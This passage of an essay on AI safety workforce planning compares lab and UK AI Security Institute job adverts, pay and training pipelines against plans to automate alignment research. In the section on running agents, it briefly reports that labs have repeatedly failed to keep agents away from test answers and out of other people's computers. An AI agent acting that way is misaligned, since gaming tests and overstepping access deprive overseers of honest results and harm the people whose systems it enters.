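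Nobody has formally checked the forecasts either. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't assessed this but thought the three types were still sound. The 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs, so there may not have been much to check. By late 2025 most technical employers agreed, which is mild evidence that automation had changed their minds.

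Another reader of the 2024 report compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This seems right, because new teams usually start with a Connector, and low demand from existing teams is weak evidence of how many new teams the field could use.

### The shortage of senior staff and managers

Employers seem to agree most about the shortage of people who can work without supervision. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers' main difficulty was finding people who can own and lead a piece of work. MATS Research explains that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations short of senior people hire only those who need little help. This leaves few places where a junior could become senior.

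Research managers are scarce too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes them as particularly hard to find, even though a good one need not be a great researcher. One author of the 2024 MATS report estimates that each manager lets an organization take on five to ten more Iterators. If 1,600 of the 2026 research fellows stayed in the field, as the usual 80% figure implies, they would need 160 to 320 managers. That is about a quarter to a half of the roughly 600 people McAleese counted in technical AI safety in 2025.

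The labs also have trouble hiring managers. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the 2024 report's emphasis on Iterators because the team considered managers its most important hires and had struggled to find them. Anthropic writes in an advert for the job that "few things can accelerate this work more than great managers".

A lab that replaced Iterators with agents may need fewer managers, because nobody has to look after an agent's career or settle its disputes with colleagues. But somebody would still have to do managers' other work, such as setting priorities and noticing when a project isn't making progress.

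*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) gives a different list of shortages. The 38 leaders of AI safety organisations surveyed said they had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Of these, only the chief of staff has an obvious place in a plan to automate alignment research. The leaders also thought one to three years of relevant experience and a short course could be enough for many jobs, though not for technical research.

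These sources are less independent than they look. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on MATS and also cites BlueDot, and its author had been in the field for only four months. BlueDot's job profiles combine what different employers said, and its article ends by recommending BlueDot's own course. Barnes doesn't say how many of the 38 leaders gave each answer. The shortage of senior people is probably real, since employers keep describing it, but none of these sources measures its size.

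### What the labs and the UK institute advertise for

The most relevant job advert is Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, for work with the team that Leike leads. It lists automated alignment research as one of seven topics, alongside scalable oversight and the safety cases that support a decision to release a model. But none of its six sample projects involves building or supervising an automated researcher. They include running experiments on AI debate and writing scripts that produce test questions, which is the kind of work Africa expected AI to take over by March 2027.

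Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), a copy of a job advert posted on June 30, 2026, has almost the same text as what appears to be an older version, although by then Claude had been writing nearly all of the team's code for at least half a year. The salary range is $350,000–$500,000, compared with $315,000–$340,000 in the older version. Anthropic may not have updated the description, so the advert is weak evidence about what new staff do.

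Google DeepMind's safety team has changed how it selects people. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that they mostly care how productive a candidate will be with strong coding agents. Candidates may use agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects most who choose not to will fail. Some of its jobs don't require an experienced researcher, though Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least three years in software, machine-learning engineering or research.

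For its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role, OpenAI wants "strong executors with excellent judgment" who would turn real failures into tests and training data. They need no background in safety. The *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* would build systems that monitor agents, and should have a sense of which experiments are likely to teach the team something. OpenAI is also advertising for a *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, an Amplifier who would run two to four loosely defined projects at a time and do whatever nobody else has time for.

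The job advert that most closely matches the work the plans leave to people is the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for its Model Transparency team, with a deadline in June 2026. All applicants must be able to "build, supervise and orchestrate AI agents" and verify their work. Scientists must also have research taste and be able to find flaws in safety claims, and they may review labs' safety cases before a model's release. A little over two months earlier, the institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* listed skill with AI coding tools as desirable but not essential. The two adverts are for different teams, so this isn't necessarily a trend.

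In 2025 the AI Security Institute's alignment team advertised for a *Research Manager*, a job that combines managing theorists and machine-learning researchers with drafting outline safety cases and recommending which outside research to fund.

| Employer and job | Experience sought | Annual pay | Work relevant to the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher or engineer | Significant engineering, some AI research | $350,000–$500,000 | Automated research, oversight and safety cases as topics |
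| OpenAI, agent safety researcher | Strong engineering or research; none in safety | $380,000–$500,000 | Evaluations and oversight systems |
| OpenAI, alignment oversight researcher | Hands-on work with large models | $250,000–$445,000 | Monitoring agents, designing evaluations |
| OpenAI, alignment programme manager | At least four years in management or operations | $162,000–$240,000 | Coordinating research projects |
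| AI Security Institute, model transparency | Record of relevant work | £85,000–£95,000; up to £115,000 for exceptional candidates | Supervising agents, reviewing safety cases |
| AI Security Institute, alignment red team | One year of professional Python, one substantial safety project | £65,000–£145,000 | Evaluations, perhaps overall risk assessments |
| AI Security Institute, alignment research manager | Managing strong technical teams | £105,000–£145,000 | Outline safety cases, choosing research to fund |

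OpenAI's pay doesn't reflect the reported shortage of people who can organise research. Its highest pay for a programme manager is below its lowest pay for either kind of researcher. Programme managers are not the same as research managers, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly complains that the whole field rewards researchers more than the people who lead organisations.

An advert can be for one vacancy or for dozens, so none of this shows how many people each employer wants.

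### Demand and supply for each human job

The match between hiring and the plans is better for some of the human jobs than for others.

**Setting direction.** Most employers expect to want more people who can set research direction soon, but few advertise for this skill separately. They ask for research taste as one quality among many. The supply is hard to judge because plenty of people want to set research agendas but few have shown they can. According to yams and colleagues, the most widely accepted way to identify a good Connector is for several experts to talk with the person over several weeks. Some growing organisations had also found that people with strong research vision were less willing to compromise, and hired better collaborators instead.

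**Formalizing questions.** If Africa is right that formalizing questions is the main constraint on alignment research, demand for people who can do it is surprisingly low. None of the lab adverts described above makes it the main task. The UK AI Security Institute does more, since its alignment team includes complexity theorists, game theorists and learning theorists. In 2025 its fund also awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million to alignment researchers, in fields from computer science to cognitive science. Africa reports, second-hand, that Google DeepMind had trouble filling theory posts. So there may already be a shortage, and it may become much larger if other employers come to share Africa's view.

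**Designing evaluations.** Demand is strongest for this skill. OpenAI and the UK institute both advertise for it, and OpenAI (2026) lists safety evaluation and the oversight of agents among its fellowship's priorities. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* is for a team that studies self-improving, highly autonomous systems. Supply is also relatively good, because building a test is a natural project for a fellow. However, most of the advertised work is building and running evaluations, which AI can increasingly do. People will be needed for longer to decide what an evaluation should measure, but employers don't recruit for that separately.

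**Running agents and their infrastructure.** Employers now expect this skill from nearly everyone, and ordinary software engineers can learn it. Security is harder to staff. Somebody has to keep agents away from test answers and out of other people's computers, which the labs have repeatedly failed to do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half the lab jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, and it found very few programmes that train people in them. Anthropic's fellowship has a separate security track for its January 2027 cohort, according to USC Viterbi (2026). Models are getting much better at security work, so this shortage could shrink before new specialists finish training.

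**Combining evidence.** This may be the most neglected job on the list. Employers mostly mention it as an extra. At the UK institute, the red team's work "could also involve" producing overall assessments of the risk from a model, and the Model Transparency advert mentions reviewing safety cases in the same way. The Model Transparency post would normally be at the second-lowest of five pay levels, which is modest for a job that requires weighing a lab's whole case for a model's safety, though more senior colleagues presumably share the work. Fellowships give little practice in it. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something like a paper, a benchmark or a dataset, which is quite different from finding a weak assumption that ten papers share.

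Labs don't use job boards to hire the people who decide on deployment, so adverts don't measure demand for them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found anecdotes about organisations that struggled to hire leaders, but no data on how many leaders the field has or needs. Labs need only a few people to make deployment decisions, and hiring someone can't easily give them the authority the job requires.

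**Independent auditing.** The UK institute is hiring at every level from junior to principal researcher, and its staff can test several companies' models before release. But it competes with the labs for the same people. Its top salary is £145,000, which would be $290,000 even at two dollars to the pound, while OpenAI's agent safety range starts at $380,000. These figures exclude the institute's generous pension contribution and OpenAI's shares. Some people will accept lower pay for independence or public service, but a plan that relies on outside auditors depends on enough people doing so.

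### Whether hiring lags behind the plans

The mismatch may mean that employers are hiring for work that will soon disappear. Africa draws that conclusion and advises funders to pay for open-ended technical work and formalization, but not for carrying out specified tasks. In Africa's view, Africa's own team should concentrate on formalization and strategic judgement, and build tools to hand the rest to AI. When the team hires for technical execution, it should look for people who can build those tools or are exceptionally good at getting work out of Claude. Africa also wants to hire many researchers with good taste, but has low confidence in this view.

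The timing supports this advice. Google DeepMind's hiring process usually takes at least a couple of months, so someone who applies in December 2026 might start in early 2027. Africa expects nearly all specified execution to be automated by March. In late 2025, some employers told MATS that Connectors would become more valuable within two years. Less than a year of that remains, and a Connector typically takes much longer than that to develop.

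Employers may instead be hiring for the automation that labs already have. Longer agent tasks at OpenAI still often need a person to step in, and Claude leads only a minority of Anthropic's research and development. Teams in that position need people who understand experiments well enough to fix them when they go wrong. Africa's own notes include evidence for this view, citing Greenblatt as saying that there is a key shortage of smart executors.

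The job that "Iterator" describes has also changed somewhat. In 2024 MATS advised comparing candidates by how fast they finished a programming test. Google DeepMind now gives candidates an AI agent and judges what they can do with it. An employer can therefore keep asking for Iterators while hiring people who spend most of their time directing and checking AI work. Employers' needs have changed more than their continued use of the term in MATS's interviews suggests, which weakens the charge that they haven't noticed automation.

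The second interpretation seems closer to the truth for the labs. They need working teams today, and a good experimenter who becomes less useful at running experiments can often move to designing them. Hiring too few experimenters would also slow the research that is supposed to produce the automated researcher. If progress were slower than Africa expects, a lab that followed the advice strictly would have many people with ideas and too few to test them.

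The argument is weaker for the field as a whole. Each employer can sensibly hire for the next year and leave others to train the people it will want in five years. Labs can shift most of their experimental work to agents within months, but they can't produce experienced judges of research that quickly. The risk of a shortage is greatest in formalization and combining evidence, where current demand gives people little reason to start learning.

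A grant that supports someone for the next two or three years would run well past the date when Africa expects execution to be automated. For a funder, paying for that person's work as an experimenter therefore looks like a poor investment, even if a lab would be right to hire the same person now.

### If juniors no longer do the work

Researchers have usually learned judgement by doing the work that AI is now taking over. yams and colleagues write that Iterators run many experiments, discuss the field's ideas with other researchers, and gradually get better at predicting results and choosing what to try next. At first, Iterators may work on something simply because they've heard it is useful. MATS decided to favour Iterators in admissions partly because, with enough experience, they often do well in jobs meant for Connectors.

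This arrangement worked because juniors were useful while they learned. A senior researcher who spent an afternoon a week with a junior got experiments in return. If an agent can run the same experiments for a few dollars an hour, the afternoon brings no immediate benefit, and the junior may later take the resulting skill to another employer. Each organisation would then prefer to hire senior people someone else has trained.

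A simple example shows how slowly the damage would appear. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers and ten leave each year. If juniors take five years to become senior and one in three succeeds, employers must take on 30 juniors a year to keep the number steady. If they cut this to ten, nothing changes for five years. After that only three or four people become senior each year, and the field starts to lose six or seven senior researchers annually. (All these numbers are invented.)

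Whether a shortage of trained people matters depends on when any handover to AI happens. A shortage that begins in 2031 does little harm if the handover comes by 2028, but if people stay permanently, it arrives just as each of them has far more AI work to oversee. A lab that is unsure which will happen has reason to keep training people, because if it stopped for five years and then restarted, it would wait another five years for newly trained people.

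Automation could also speed up learning. A newcomer with a team of agents can see the results of more experiments in a month than an earlier generation saw in a year. Someone who wrote down a prediction before each experiment would get plenty of practice at judging ideas. But agents also make it easy to skip this and read only the final summary. In the coding experiments described earlier, beginners often handed over work with errors they hadn't noticed and so couldn't learn from.

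Fellowships replace some of the lost experience, but they are short and mostly teach execution. Anthropic's programme runs for four months at a time, and fellows choose from projects proposed by mentors and help shape them. Employers told MATS Research that a typical three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. They wanted longer trials and standard written assessments from mentors, covering taste and independence as well as speed. Some also wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people. These shorter trials would help employers find people who already have good judgement, but would do little to develop it.

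So far the loss of junior posts is only a forecast. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows later worked full time on AI safety at the company. If nearly all of the 200 have finished, about 70 fellows were hired, many more than the 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted there in September 2025. The UK institute's red team was open to juniors in March 2026, and OpenAI takes people who are new to safety. Most of these jobs require real engineering ability, so they are better described as entry-level posts in alignment than as first jobs.

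If employers do stop offering junior posts, funders may be the only ones with a reason to pay for them. Africa's advice to stop funding people who carry out other people's ideas makes sense when the aim is to get experiments done. But applying it to training would remove support from the people most likely to become the senior researchers Africa wants to hire. A funder could avoid this by paying juniors to learn and judging the grant on whether their predictions and choices of experiment improve, rather than on how much work they produce.
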